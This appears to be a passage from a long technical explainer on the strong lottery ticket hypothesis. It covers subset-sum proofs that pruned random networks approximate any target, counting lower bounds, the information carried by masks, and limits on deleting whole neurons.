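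A target neuron with d inputs needs one block of intermediate neurons per input. The mask cuts every connection into a block except those from its own input, so the blocks do not interfere. Each block uses about log(d/ε) neurons to approximate one weight with an error of at most ε/d, so the errors add up to at most ε.

A layer with 500 inputs and 500 outputs has 250,000 weights. If each weight had its own block of 18 neurons, the intermediate layer would need 4.5 million neurons. Pensia and colleagues avoid this by letting all the outputs share the same blocks. Each intermediate neuron keeps one incoming weight but has an outgoing weight to each of the 500 outputs. The mask can keep the connection to one output and delete the connection to another, so each output can use a different subset of the neurons in a block. The intermediate layer then needs only 500 blocks, one for each input, which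 reduces its width to 9,000 neurons. The proof chooses subsets by deleting outgoing weights because deleting a neuron's incoming weight would remove that neuron for every output.

Sharing creates another dependence, because the subset sum problems for different outputs use the same incoming weights. The proof handles this with the union bound: the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the failures are independent. To keep the total within 1%, each of the 250,000 problems may fail with a chance of at most 0.01/250,000, or 4 in 100 million. Since the block size depends on the logarithm of this chance, meeting the stricter limit requires only a modest increase in block size.

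The last step is to control errors across layers. The proof assumes that each layer's table of weights has spectral norm at most 1, so multiplying a list of numbers by the table never increases the list's length (the square root of its sum of squares). ReLU never increases the distance between two lists either. An error therefore doesn't grow as it passes through a layer, and each layer adds only about ε/2l of its own. After l layers, the total error is at most (1 + ε/2l)^l − 1, which is below ε. For ten layers and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.005.

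The resulting theorem starts from a random network of depth 2l whose intermediate layers have width

C d log(d²l / min{ε, δ})

With probability at least 1 − δ, this one network contains an ε-approximation of every target network of width d and depth l that meets the norm condition. A different mask selects each one. If a dog detector, a cat detector and a network that labels every dog as a cat all meet these conditions, the same random weights contain close copies of all three. In the same paper, Pensia and colleagues prove a lower bound that nearly matches this width for networks of constant depth.

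### Building a weight digit by digit

Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) independently reached a logarithmic bound in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, without using Lueker's theorem. Their idea resembles writing a number in binary. For example, the weight 0.8125 is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16. Seven binary digits are enough to approximate any weight between 0 and 1 with an error below 0.01. If the random network contains pieces close to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a mask can select those that add up to approximately a given weight.

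Uniform random weights rarely supply the small pieces. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 falls between 1/128 and 1/64 once in 128 draws on average. Orseau and colleagues instead draw weights from a distribution whose density is proportional to 1/w between a minimum and a maximum size. Under this distribution, a weight is as likely to lie between 1/128 and 1/64 as between 1/4 and 1/2, so every digit is equally easy to find.

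Random pieces only approximate the powers of two, and the errors could leave gaps that the later pieces are too small to fill. The proof therefore uses pieces that shrink by a factor of 2/3 at each step, where piece i may lie anywhere between (2/3)^(i+1) and (2/3)^i. It builds a weight by going through the pieces from largest to smallest and subtracting piece i whenever what remains of the weight is at least (2/3)^i. After step i, the remainder is always at most (2/3)^i. Any shrinking factor from about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, up to 1 would work.

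Suppose the target is 0.8, the error must be below 0.01, and the available pieces include 0.5, 0.22, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.006 at steps 1, 3, 7, 9 and 12. The rule subtracts these five and skips the others, so the remainder falls from 0.8 to 0.3, 0.08, 0.03, 0.01 and then 0.004. The mask keeps the five subtracted pieces, which add up to 0.796.

The constants in this argument are small and explicit. For ε = 0.01, 88 draws from the special distribution are enough to build every number between 0 and 1 with 99% probability. In a network, the pieces are products of two random weights, and their signs must also be right, so each target weight needs more pieces. Orseau and colleagues give an example with ten layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01. By their calculation, the theorem of Malach and colleagues requires up to 2 × 10^15 intermediate neurons per target weight, while theirs requires 630.

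Orseau and colleagues had also conjectured, with some experimental support, that ordinary uniform weights would be enough if arbitrary subset sums were allowed. Pensia and colleagues proved this with Lueker's theorem. Their network is also narrower by a factor of about d, because Orseau and colleagues give each target weight its own intermediate neurons.

### Comparing the sizes

A two-layer target whose input, hidden layer and output all have width 500 has 500,000 weights. The next table compares the three bounds for this target at ε = 0.01, using natural logarithms and leaving out constant factors. The second numerical column converts width into the number of random weights per target weight.

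| Proof | Width of intermediate layers | Value | Random weights per target weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malach and colleagues | d⁵l²/ε² | about 10^18 | about 5 × 10^15 |
| Orseau and colleagues | d² log(d^1.5 l/ε) | about 4 million | about 15,000 |
| Pensia and colleagues | d log(d²l/ε) | about 9,000 | about 35 |

For the bound of Pensia and colleagues, the logarithm is 17.7, so the intermediate layers are about 18 times as wide as the target's. The starting network alternates these wide layers with layers of the original width, 500. Each target layer of 500 × 500 weights therefore becomes two tables of about 500 × 9,000 and 9,000 × 500, and the number of weights grows by a factor of about 35 (2 × 17.7). If every layer were 18 times as wide, there would be more than 300 times as many weights between two hidden layers.

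The omitted constants matter for any practical use of these figures, but they don't change the comparison between the first and last rows, which differ by a factor of 10^14. Pensia and colleagues had objected that a polynomial bound could not explain the ImageNet experiment of Ramanujan and colleagues. In that experiment, a random network with only about three times as many weights as a trained network contained a subnetwork that matched the trained network's accuracy. A factor of 35 is much closer to three, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the experiment matched the accuracy of a convolutional network, while the theorem guarantees nearly identical outputs for fully connected networks.

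### A test with handwritten digits

Pensia and colleagues also tried to build a trained network out of random numbers. The trained network was a digit classifier with 500 hidden neurons and 397,000 weights, which classified 97.19% of the MNIST test images correctly. With ε = 0.01 and C = 3, they drew a separate set of about 21 random coefficients for each weight and used an optimisation program to find the subset whose sum came closest to the weight. When they replaced every weight with its subset sum, the accuracy was still 97.19%.

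The computation took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores, or about seven seconds of one core's time per weight. Most errors were well below 0.01. This fits the estimate that thousands of subsets lie within 0.01 of a given target, because the best of them should be much closer.

The paper reports that the program approximated the 397,000 weights "with 3,725,871 coefficients", or about 9.4 per weight. Drawing 21 coefficients for every weight would have required 8,337,000. The reported figure may count only the coefficients that the program kept, because a typical subset of 21 numbers contains ten or eleven of them. Some sets may also have been smaller, since Pensia and colleagues mention that they could use fewer coefficients when the range of the random numbers closely matched the range of the weights. The paper does not define the count, so 9.4 is not a reliable measure of over-parameterisation.

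The experiment confirms that subset sums can replace trained weights without loss of accuracy, but it did not prune a random ReLU network. Each weight had its own coefficients, with no sharing between outputs and no intermediate ReLU, and the researchers tuned the range of the random numbers to the target. The program also used the trained weights as input.

In another experiment, they used edge-popup to search for good subnetworks without a target network to approximate. They compared random networks built like their construction, with five pairs of coefficients per weight, to wide random networks with about the same number of weights. Accuracy depended on how the connections were arranged, even though a similar number of weights should allow similar approximations. Adding the intermediate ReLUs also lowered accuracy when few weights remained.

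### The conditions of the theorems

The theorems limit the size of the target's weights. Malach and colleagues require each layer to have a spectral norm of at most 1 and no weight above 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. Without a limit on the norms, errors could grow from layer to layer. If each of ten layers could double the length of its input, an early error could be 1,024 times larger at the output.

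The logarithm makes this problem manageable. Imitating the weights 1,024 times as precisely multiplies the polynomial bound by about a million, but adds only about 7 to the logarithm. Orseau and colleagues worked out the general case, without the assumption on the spectral norm. The required precision then grows exponentially with the number of layers, but the number of intermediate neurons per weight grows only about linearly. In their example with ten layers, that number rises from 630 to 2,450.

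The theorems also assume inputs of length at most 1. An image of 784 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, can have a length of up to 28. To keep the final error at ε, the approximation must then be 28 times as precise on inputs of length 1. This multiplies the polynomial width by 784 but again adds only about 3 to the logarithm.

The initial weights must also come from a suitable distribution. Pensia and colleagues allow any distribution that contains a uniform part around zero, such as a standard bell curve, whereas Orseau and colleagues use a special distribution that engineers normally don't. Practical initialisation also shrinks the weights as the layers get wider, which none of the three constructions does. For uniform weights, Malach and colleagues note that multiplying the network's output by a constant can correct for this.

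The construction also needs a random network twice as deep as the target, because one with the same number of layers lacks the intermediate neurons that the construction uses. *A General Framework for Proving the Equivariant Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Ferbach, Tsirigotis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Rebekka Burkholz later reduced the requirement for a target of l layers from 2l layers to l + 1, but that her construction no longer uses the smallest possible number of weights. The paper keeps the doubled depth and extends the theorem to networks with built-in symmetries, such as those whose output changes in a corresponding way when the input image is rotated.

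Finally, the theorems place no restrictions on the choice of mask. They state that a suitable mask exists for each target, and the proofs construct it by comparing the random weights with the target's weights one by one. Even with the target's weights, finding the best subset is computationally hard in general. Someone who wants a dog detector and has only labelled photographs does not have these weights, so cannot follow the construction.

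## What the count measures: the information in the mask

Subset-sum arguments show that a logarithmic excess of weights is enough. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* proves, just by counting masks and targets, that no construction for shallow networks can manage with far fewer. The count also helps determine how much of the target circuit comes from the random weights and how much from the choice of mask.

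### Why far fewer weights cannot be enough

Suppose we want to approximate any single target weight between −1 and 1 by a subset sum, with an error below 0.01. We can place 100 values in this interval so that any two are more than 0.02 apart. One subset sum can lie within 0.01 of at most one of them, so approximating all 100 takes at least 100 different subsets. Six numbers have only 64 subsets, so we need at least seven, however carefully we choose them.

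Pensia and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a whole table of weights. Their targets are the linear maps x → Wx, where W is a d × d table with spectral norm at most 1. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose as many of these maps as possible, subject to the condition that any two differ by more than 2ε on some input of length at most 1.
2. A subnetwork can ε-approximate at most one of the chosen maps. If it were within ε of two of them, those two would be within 2ε of each other.
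3. Treat each table as a point in a space with d² dimensions. The tables within 2ε of a given one fill a region with the same shape as the whole class, but smaller by a factor of 2ε in every dimension, so its volume is (2ε)^(d²) times as large. These regions must cover the whole class, because otherwise we could have chosen another map. There are therefore at least (1/2ε)^(d²) chosen maps.
4. A starting network with M weights has at most 2^M masks, so it has at most 2^M subnetworks.

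Covering all the chosen maps requires 2^M to be at least (1/2ε)^(d²), which means that

M ≥ d² log₂(1/2ε)

For d = 500 and ε = 0.01, there are at least 50^250,000 chosen maps, or about 10^425,000, so M must be at least 1.41 million. A similar volume argument gives an upper limit of 101^250,000 maps, which corresponds to 1.66 million weights. The simpler expression d² log₂(1/ε) gives about 1.7 million, so it is accurate up to a small constant factor.

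A starting network with one hidden layer of width s has 2sd weights, so s must be at least 1,411, nearly three times the target's width. The upper bound from subset sums, leaving out its constant, gives a width of about 8,500 for the same map. Part of the gap comes from the upper bound's logarithm, which contains d as well as 1/ε.

The theorem requires only that, for each target taken separately, the random network has at least an even chance of containing an approximation. Any one draw of the weights can approximate at most 2^M of the chosen maps. If there were more than twice that many maps, the average chance of approximating one would be below a half, so at least one map would fail the requirement. Allowing failure half the time therefore lowers the bound by only one weight.

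The proof also holds for every distribution of the starting weights, including the special distribution of Orseau and colleagues. Someone who set all the weights by hand, knowing the class of targets but not which target to expect, would face the same limit.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound applies to a whole class of targets, and a particular simple function may well appear in a much smaller network. For instance, deleting every weight gives the map that always outputs zero. A starting network with 10,000 weights has about 10^3,010 masks, so it can reach at most one in 10^421,000 of the chosen maps. A map picked at random from that collection will almost certainly be missing. But a dog detector isn't a random choice, and we can't tell from the count whether it belongs to the small fraction within reach.

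The bound is also tight only when the number of layers stays constant. A target with ten layers of width 500 has 2.5 million weights. The upper bound is then about 97 million random weights, before multiplying by its constant, while the lower bound is still 1.4 million because it counts only single linear maps. We can't simply multiply the lower bound by ten, because different settings of a deep network's weights may compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. A sharper bound would require counting the different functions, a problem Pensia and colleagues leave open.

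### The mask as a description of the target

Suppose two people have identical copies of a large random network, and one wants to send the other a particular linear map with 250,000 weights. She can send either the weights, to the required precision, or a mask. There are at least 50^250,000 distinguishable maps, so for nearly all of them she needs at least about 1.41 million bits either way, or 5.6 per target weight. Sharing the random network changes how she encodes the map but doesn't shorten the message.

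The dog detector, the cat detector and the network that labels every dog as a cat can all come from the same starting weights and differ only in their masks.

A mask usually has more bits than the description it encodes. In their test with handwritten digits, Pensia and colleagues planned to use about 21 random numbers for each target weight, so the mask has 21 bits per weight. Those numbers have about two million subsets, of which around 8,900 should sum to within 0.01 of a target near zero. The mask can select any of these, which accounts for about 13 of the 21 bits. The remaining eight are close to the 6.6 bits needed to specify one value out of 100.

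This also explains why masks from a trained copy raised the accuracy of an untrained digit classifier above chance, while random masks did not. As Zhou and colleagues point out, only the mask carried information from training back to the initial network.

### A graph that can become any circuit

One participant in the 2021 discussion of *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* proposed a graph with no randomness, in which several edges join every pair of nodes, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. By keeping some edges and deleting others, we can give any two nodes whatever total weight we like, so a mask can turn the graph into any circuit with the same number of nodes. The participant thought it would be wrong to say that the graph contained anything useful to begin with.

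If a pair of nodes has seven edges, with weights halving from 1 to 1/64, the mask 0101101 keeps the edges 1/2, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64. These add up to 0.703, and the mask is this number written in binary. (Negative weights need some negative edges, but nothing else changes.) Anyone who knows the weight each digit stands for can read the whole circuit off the mask without looking at the graph, which is the same whether the circuit detects dogs or adds two numbers.

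A random network has irregular, random weights in place of the powers of two. Reading its masks requires a list of those weights, but the list does not depend on the task.

Another participant compared the claim that the network is already there to a sculptor's remark that the statue is already inside the stone and he only removes the extra pieces. The participant wrote that this is technically true, but that all the information distinguishing the statue from any other stone comes from the removal. The stone contributes only trivial constraints, such as being larger than the statue. For the linear maps above, the bound implies that the random network needs at least 1.41 million weights and that the mask carries about as many bits.

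The comparison would fail for a starting network that needed only a short mask. In a trained network with two separate halves, one for detecting dogs and one for detecting cats, choosing which half to keep takes one bit, although describing the dog half from scratch might take millions. The weights supply nearly all the information, so it's fair to say the network contained a dog detector. The same would be true of a random network if 1,000 bits were enough to pick out its dog detector.

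For any given set of random weights, 1,000-bit messages can specify at most 2^1000 of the more than 2^1,400,000 distinguishable maps, because there are only 2^1000 such messages. A function has a fair chance of being among them only if random networks tend to produce it, which may be true of edge detectors.

A commenter replying to the sculptor comment argued on similar grounds that the starting point matters. They reasoned that most models that fit the training data would do badly on new data, so if training works by discarding models from an initial collection, that collection must already favour models that generalise. This inference is reasonable, but a general preference for simple or smooth functions is much less specific than a dog detector. The preference comes from the network's design and the distribution of its weights, and it would be the same if the task were to recognise cats.

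### How much the mask has learned from the data

The length of a mask limits how much information it can carry about the task, but a long mask may carry none. Edge-popup's ImageNet mask keeps 30% of 69 million weights, and such a mask can take up to 61 million bits to specify. A random mask with the same density is just as long but useless for classification.

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, therefore use the mutual information between the mask and the training data. This is the average number of bits by which knowing the mask reduces uncertainty about the data. It is zero for a mask chosen without looking at the data. They mainly study subnetworks whose weights are trained after pruning, like the winning tickets of Frankle and Carbin, and ask why finding good ones before training takes so much computation.

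They define an effective parameter count, which is roughly

p_eff = (mutual information between mask and data) + (number of weights kept)

In the exact version, a logarithmic factor multiplies the second term to account for the precision of the weights. A mask learned from data is itself a set of trained parameters, each zero or one, and these can outnumber the weights that survive. The table gives the most information a mask can carry in a network with a million weights.

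| Share of weights kept | Weights kept | Most bits the mask can carry | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 722,000 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 286,000 | 5.7 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 81,000 | 8.1 |

So two networks with 50,000 weights each may have very different effective numbers of parameters. The number is about 50,000 if the mask does not depend on the data, and about 336,000, leaving out the logarithmic factor, if the mask contains as much information about the data as it can hold.

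The main theorem extends a result by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke called the law of robustness. Suppose the labels contain noise, so that even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ². A network whose training error is clearly below σ² must have memorised some of the noise. The theorem states that, with high probability, such a network satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ C √(nd/p_eff)

Here n is the number of training examples and d the number of inputs in each. The Lipschitz constant, Lip(f), is the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. C depends on how far the training error falls below σ² and on the permitted chance of failure, among other things. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. Reducing the effective parameter count from 47 million to 470,000 raises the lower limit on Lip(f) tenfold. The network can still memorise the noise, but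 its output must then change abruptly between nearby inputs, which makes it less robust.

The proof starts from the fact that a network can get below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the noise. A smooth function chosen independently of the data almost never correlates much with the noise. Choosing the function after seeing the data can increase the correlation, but the possible gain depends on how much information about the data goes into the choice. That information can enter through the mask or the kept weights, so the two terms in p_eff together limit it.

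Kumar and colleagues also give an example in which all the learning consists of choosing the mask. The hidden neurons keep their random weights, and the mask can only remove whole neurons. Each neuron has a bias of −0.8, so it responds only to inputs that line up closely with its weights. If the layer is exponentially wide, every training example has a neuron that responds to it and to none of the others. A mask that keeps one such neuron for each of the n examples memorises the training set.

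With ten inputs, roughly one random neuron in 10^24 lies close enough to a given example of length 1. Specifying that neuron takes about 80 bits, or eight per input. That is enough to write down the example to moderate precision, so the mask that selects the neuron has stored the data.

A mask that keeps s weights out of p can encode at most about s log₂ p bits. If a smooth fit requires on the order of nd bits and s is much smaller than nd, then p must grow exponentially with nd/s. Keeping very few weights can therefore require an extremely wide starting network, even though a logarithmic excess is enough when the mask may keep many.

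### Masks chosen without data

The theorem implies that a very sparse network can fit noisy data smoothly only if its mask carries a great deal of information about the data. Kumar and colleagues posit that pruning during or after training produces such masks and that pruning at initialisation mostly does not, but the theorem doesn't establish which methods do. SynFlow doesn't use the data, so the mutual information between its mask and the data is exactly zero. SNIP and GraSP use gradients measured on the data before training, and for these methods low mutual information is an assumption.

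Mutual information is very hard to compute for networks of realistic size. Kumar and colleagues calculated it for networks with 21 parameters and six training examples. Masks based on the trained weights carried more information than those from SNIP and GraSP. At high sparsity, however, every method deleted an entire layer, and the researchers doubt that this experiment is representative.

For larger networks, they measured how many noisy examples a pruned network could memorise. One test used 30 random inputs with random labels and was repeated over 250 networks and datasets. Others used clothing images with added noise and a noisy version of CIFAR-10. With the same number of weights left, networks pruned by Frankle and Carbin's repeated procedure memorised more examples than those pruned at initialisation. This agrees with the theory, but a mask might also help by leaving a network that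 gradient descent can train more easily.

In another experiment, they tracked how strongly a network's outputs correlated with the noise in 1,000 training labels. The correlation rose during each round of training and fell each time they pruned. It broke down after about nine rounds, with roughly 10% of the weights left. When they added noise to the gradients, the correlation disappeared, which suggests that the gradients carry the information. But the correlation depends on both the mask and the trained weights, so it doesn't measure how much information is in the mask alone.

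The theory allows a good mask to be found while the weights are still random, but it implies that the search must use the data. Testing every subnetwork on the training set and keeping the best would produce a highly informative mask without training any weights, but it would take an impossible amount of computation. Kumar and colleagues accept that edge-popup also increases the mutual information, but add that such methods have not been demonstrated at the scale of ImageNet. Ramanujan and colleagues did report a result on ImageNet, although their masked network performed worse than the same network after ordinary training.

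Finding a mask that classifies accurately is also a much less constrained task than finding one that copies a given network. The mask doesn't have to reproduce any particular set of trained weights, so a great many masks may work. The 60,000 training labels of MNIST contain at most 199,000 bits, since each is one of ten digits, whereas writing out the 266,000 weights of Frankle and Carbin's digit classifier at 6.6 bits each would take about 1.8 million bits.

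High mutual information doesn't guarantee a good network either. A mask could encode the training set in a pattern unrelated to classifying it, and the theorem gives only a lower limit on Lip(f), so the actual value may be far higher. The theorem also applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level. Kumar and colleagues note that large language models usually see each training example only once and don't fit the data this closely, so the result doesn't apply to them.

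## 2021 to 2026: the dispute over circuits in the intact network, and the limits of deleting whole neurons

John Wentworth's 2021 LessWrong post *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* responds to a popular summary of the idea. In that summary, which the post credits to Daniel Kokotajlo, a random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and training strengthens it while weakening all the others. The summary combines the strong lottery ticket hypothesis with the untested conjecture about what training does. Wentworth found the picture useful but doubted its strongest form. He wrote that modern networks are big, but not big enough to contain dog-recognising circuits before training.

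### How the argument went

Several commenters thought published results already refuted him. One pointed to the supermasks of Zhou and colleagues. Another cited the logarithmic theorems and the large number of subgraphs, but admitted that they had not read the paper and did not know whether a circuit present at initialisation is easy for gradient descent to find.

Wentworth replied that none of the neurons in such a subnetwork need respond to dogs while the rest of the network is connected, so nothing would lead SGD to strengthen them. He also narrowed his claim to single neurons. He would accept the lottery picture if a random network had a neuron that reliably detected dogs and the network merely learned to use its output during training.

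The commenter who had cited the theorems proposed loosening the standard to a linear combination of neurons, which gradient descent could find quite easily. Wentworth agreed that the right standard was probably looser than one neuron and different from pruning.

The two sides mostly agreed about the theorems but disagreed about which sense of "contains" matters for training. We can estimate how large a random network must be to contain a working circuit in each sense.

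### Counting the neurons of the intact network

Suppose a function takes b bits to specify, and a random neuron has about a 2^−b chance of computing it. Among N random neurons, we then expect about N × 2^−b to compute the function, so we need about 2^b neurons to expect one that does. A trillion neurons (about 2^40) are enough for functions of up to about 40 bits, and each further bit doubles the number needed.

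A network with a trillion weights, by comparison, has masks of up to a trillion bits but far fewer neurons. If its hidden layers are 10,000 neurons wide, each table of weights between them holds 100 million weights. The network therefore has about 10,000 tables and 100 million neurons, which cover only 27 bits.

An edge detector fits comfortably within this limit. If it is a 3 × 3 grid of weights, each negative, zero or positive, there are 19,683 possible grids. Specifying one takes about 14 bits, and we would expect to find it among 20,000 random neurons. A dog detector is too large, because 40 bits describe only six weights at 6.6 bits per weight, which is enough to tell 100 values apart.

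Ferré and colleagues prove a version of this count for a simple case. The target is one ReLU neuron with no bias and a weight vector of length 1. We may keep one random neuron and multiply its output by any constant. If the angle between the two neurons' weight vectors is θ, some input of length 1 gives the random neuron a weighted sum of zero and the target a weighted sum of sin θ. The random neuron then outputs 0 whatever the constant, so the error is at least sin θ. An error of at most ε therefore requires the two weight vectors to point in almost the same direction.

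This is extremely unlikely in high dimensions. For ε = 0.1, the chance is about one in eight billion with ten inputs and about 4 in 10^101 with 100 inputs. These are 33 bits and 333 bits, or about 3.3 bits per input, so the number of random neurons needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The count applies only to reliable detectors. One commenter thought Wentworth overstated how wrong the naive picture is, because a neuron takes part in many subcircuits and a very low standard of reliability might be enough. Wentworth called this plausible. Weak detectors are much easier to find. If the neurons' responses behaved like random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, the best of a trillion would have a correlation of about 0.22 with any given target. That is far too weak to recognise dogs, but training might be able to build on it.

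### Simple functions turn up more often

The chance of finding a function at random also depends on how many settings of the weights compute it. Random networks produce some functions far more often than others. If all functions were equally likely, b would be the logarithm of the number of functions.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, calculate a lower limit on the chance that a whole random network, with nothing deleted, computes the same function as a small one. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. They call the small network the teacher. Suppose both networks have one hidden layer and no biases. The random network matches the teacher if two things happen:

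1. As many of its hidden neurons as the teacher has get exactly the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights.
2. All its other hidden neurons get an outgoing weight of zero. Their incoming weights can then be anything, because they no longer affect the output.

With d inputs, n* hidden neurons in the teacher and n in the random network, this fixes dn* incoming weights and n outgoing ones. The chance of a match is therefore at least

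Q^−(dn* + n)

A random network with 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons and 4-bit weights (16 possible values each) has 5,050 weights, so the chance of any one complete setting is 2^−20,200. Matching a teacher with the same inputs and five hidden neurons only requires 550 of these weights to have particular values, so the chance of a match is at least 2^−2,200. Simple functions are therefore much more likely than complex ones, because they leave most of the weights free.

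Even the favoured functions are very unlikely to appear in a single draw, since we would have to draw about 2^2,200 networks to expect one that matches the teacher in this way. Letting any five of the 50 hidden neurons reproduce the teacher reduces that number by a factor of at most 2^28. With 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 50, the guaranteed minimum chance of a match falls to 2^−6,000, because 995 surplus neurons must now all draw an outgoing weight of zero. Although a wider network is more likely to have a suitable mask, it is harder for the intact network to behave as if that mask had been applied.

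In deeper networks the penalty for width is larger, because each surplus neuron connects to several of the teacher's neurons in the next layer, and all of those connections must be zero. Buzaglo and colleagues show that the penalty shrinks if each neuron also has its own random multiplier. If a neuron's multiplier and bias are both zero, it outputs zero, so its outgoing connections can have any value.

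They wanted to explain why networks that fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data. Suppose we draw random networks until one classifies every training example correctly. If each draw has probability p of matching the teacher, this takes at most about 1/p draws on average. We are in effect choosing from about 1/p candidates, and with fewer candidates, it is less likely that one fits by luck. In the example with 50 hidden neurons, their bound guarantees an error below 5%, with 95% confidence, after about 31,000 training examples. A bound based on all 5,050 weights would require about 280,000. Earlier experiments had found that networks drawn this way generalise as well as those trained with SGD, but the method is so slow that the experiments could use only a few dozen training examples.

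Nobody knows how small the teacher could be for real images. Buzaglo and colleagues estimate how small it would have to be for their bound to account for the accuracy of two standard ImageNet classifiers: about 241,000 parameters for ResNet18 and 159,000 for ResNet50. Even at 2 bits each, 159,000 parameters amount to 318,000 bits, while a trillion neurons cover only 40. The same reasoning applies to single neurons, because a neuron in a late layer is the output of a network made of all the layers below it. The estimate suggests that a preference for simple functions is far too weak to close the gap. It doesn't prove that no random network has a dog-detecting neuron, because the formula gives only a lower limit on the chance and a teacher that small may not exist.

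### Weighted sums and neuron deletion

When the neurons are in a single hidden layer, the commenter's looser standard is the random features model. Malach and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this model is closely related to deleting whole neurons.

Random features can do whatever neuron deletion can, because deleting a neuron is the same as giving it a coefficient of zero. Malach and colleagues prove a converse. Suppose a weighted sum of n random neurons, with coefficients of limited size, can usually achieve an average squared error of at most ε. Then a random network whose width is polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of the coefficients very probably contains a neuron-subnetwork that does as well, once we multiply its output by a constant.

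This is because we can divide a very wide hidden layer into many groups of n neurons, and most groups have a good set of coefficients. The random output weights will not equal those coefficients, but a mask can keep only the neurons whose output weights are suitable. With enough groups, the sum over all of them approximates the desired combination. The multiplying constant corrects the overall scale and does not affect a classifier that only checks whether the output is positive.

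The equivalence means that neuron deletion has the same weaknesses as random features. Two members of the team, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir, had proved in 2019 that random features cannot efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron when the inputs come from a standard bell curve. Either the number of random neurons or the size of the coefficients must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Pritish Kamath and colleagues later showed that the number of neurons must grow exponentially however large the coefficients are.

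Malach and colleagues concluded that deleting weights is significantly more powerful than deleting neurons. But the hard targets in these proofs can have very large biases, up to the order of d⁴ for d inputs, or 100 million for 100 inputs. Ferré and colleagues point out that these biases might be part of what made the targets hard. Yehudai and Shamir confirmed to them privately that a proof without the large biases would need a fundamentally different approach.

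### A single neuron without a bias

Ferré and colleagues supplied such a proof in 2026. Their target is one ReLU neuron with d inputs, no bias and all weights equal to 1. The starting network has one hidden layer, with incoming weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. In the main theorem, all its output weights are 1. An extension allows any output weights bounded away from zero, such as weights chosen at random from 1 and −1.

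If the hidden layer has fewer than c₀d/ε neurons, where c₀ is a fixed constant, then by the theorem every choice of neurons to keep very probably leaves an error of at least a constant times ε. This required number of neurons stops growing once it is exponential in d, so the theorem gives no stronger requirement for extremely small ε. Deleting individual weights requires only about d log(d/ε) neurons. The table compares the two expressions for 100 inputs, without the constants.

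| Error (ε) | Neuron deletion needs at least (d/ε) | Weight deletion needs at most (d log(d/ε)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 691 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 921 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 1,382 |
| 0.000001 | 100,000,000 | 1,842 |

The difference matters most in deep networks, which need a very small ε for each neuron.

The proof uses inputs with only two nonzero entries: one entry, t, varies and its neighbour is fixed at 1. The target outputs σ(t + 1), which is zero up to t = −1 and then rises in a straight line, so its graph bends only at t = −1. A random neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 on the same two inputs computes σ(0.5t − 1), which bends at t = 2. If the mask keeps this neuron, the sum also bends at t = 2, where the target's graph is straight.

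A straight line cannot follow a bend, so a stray bend causes an error proportional to ε within a stretch of length ε around it. Only another neuron that bends by a similar amount in the opposite direction, at almost the same place, can offset it. This is impossible if all output weights are 1, because ReLU only bends upwards. It is possible with random signs, but the second neuron has its own weights on all the other inputs, so it adds a new stray bend on nearly every other path. The subnetwork has to match the target on all d/2 paths that use separate pairs of inputs.

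Ferré and colleagues turn this into a random walk. They divide each path into stretches of length ε, add the kept neurons one at a time, and count the stretches that contain an uncancelled bend. The count starts at one because the target's own bend still needs a match. Each new neuron raises the count with at least some fixed probability and lowers it with less than half that probability, even under the generous assumption that any neuron landing in a stretch with an uncancelled bend cancels it. The count therefore tends to rise, and the approximation succeeds only if the count returns to zero on every path.

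The proof caps the count at T, a number proportional to 1/ε, which can only make success easier. The chance that k kept neurons succeed on one path is then exponentially small in k or T, whichever is smaller. Success on all d/2 paths has a chance of at most

p_k ≤ e^(−c·min(k, T)·d)

where c is a positive constant.

### Why the number of subsets does not help

This is the chance for one choice of k neurons, and a network with N hidden neurons has C(N, k) such choices, where C(N, k) is the binomial coefficient. By the union bound, the chance that at least one choice succeeds is at most the sum of C(N, k) × p_k over all k. In the subset sum problem, the exponential number of subsets made success likely, but here the number of choices is too small to make up for how unlikely each one is to succeed.

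The first case is small subsets, illustrated here with c = 0.2, 100 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons. There are about 8 × 10^17 ways to keep five neurons, and each has a chance of at most e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, of succeeding. The chance that any of them succeeds is therefore at most about 3 × 10^−26. Keeping one more neuron multiplies the number of choices by less than 10,000 but divides the limit on each choice's chance by e^20, or almost 500 million.

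For large subsets, the upper limit on the chance stops falling at about e^(−c′d/ε), where c′ is another constant. There are 2^N subsets in total, which is enough to offset such a small chance only when N is of the order d/ε. With c′ = 0.2, d = 100 and ε = 0.01, that happens at about 2,900 neurons.

Comparing the number of masks with the number of targets does not reveal this obstacle. A target with 100 weights at 6.6 bits each takes 660 bits to describe, and a layer of 1,000 neurons has 2^1000 neuron masks, so there are far more masks than targets. But almost all these masks select functions with hundreds of stray bends, which are not close to any single neuron. Approximating one weight by a subset sum requires only one number to be right. Here the sum has to be right on more than 10,000 stretches at once (50 paths with over 200 stretches each), and each condition uses up some of the mask's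 bits.

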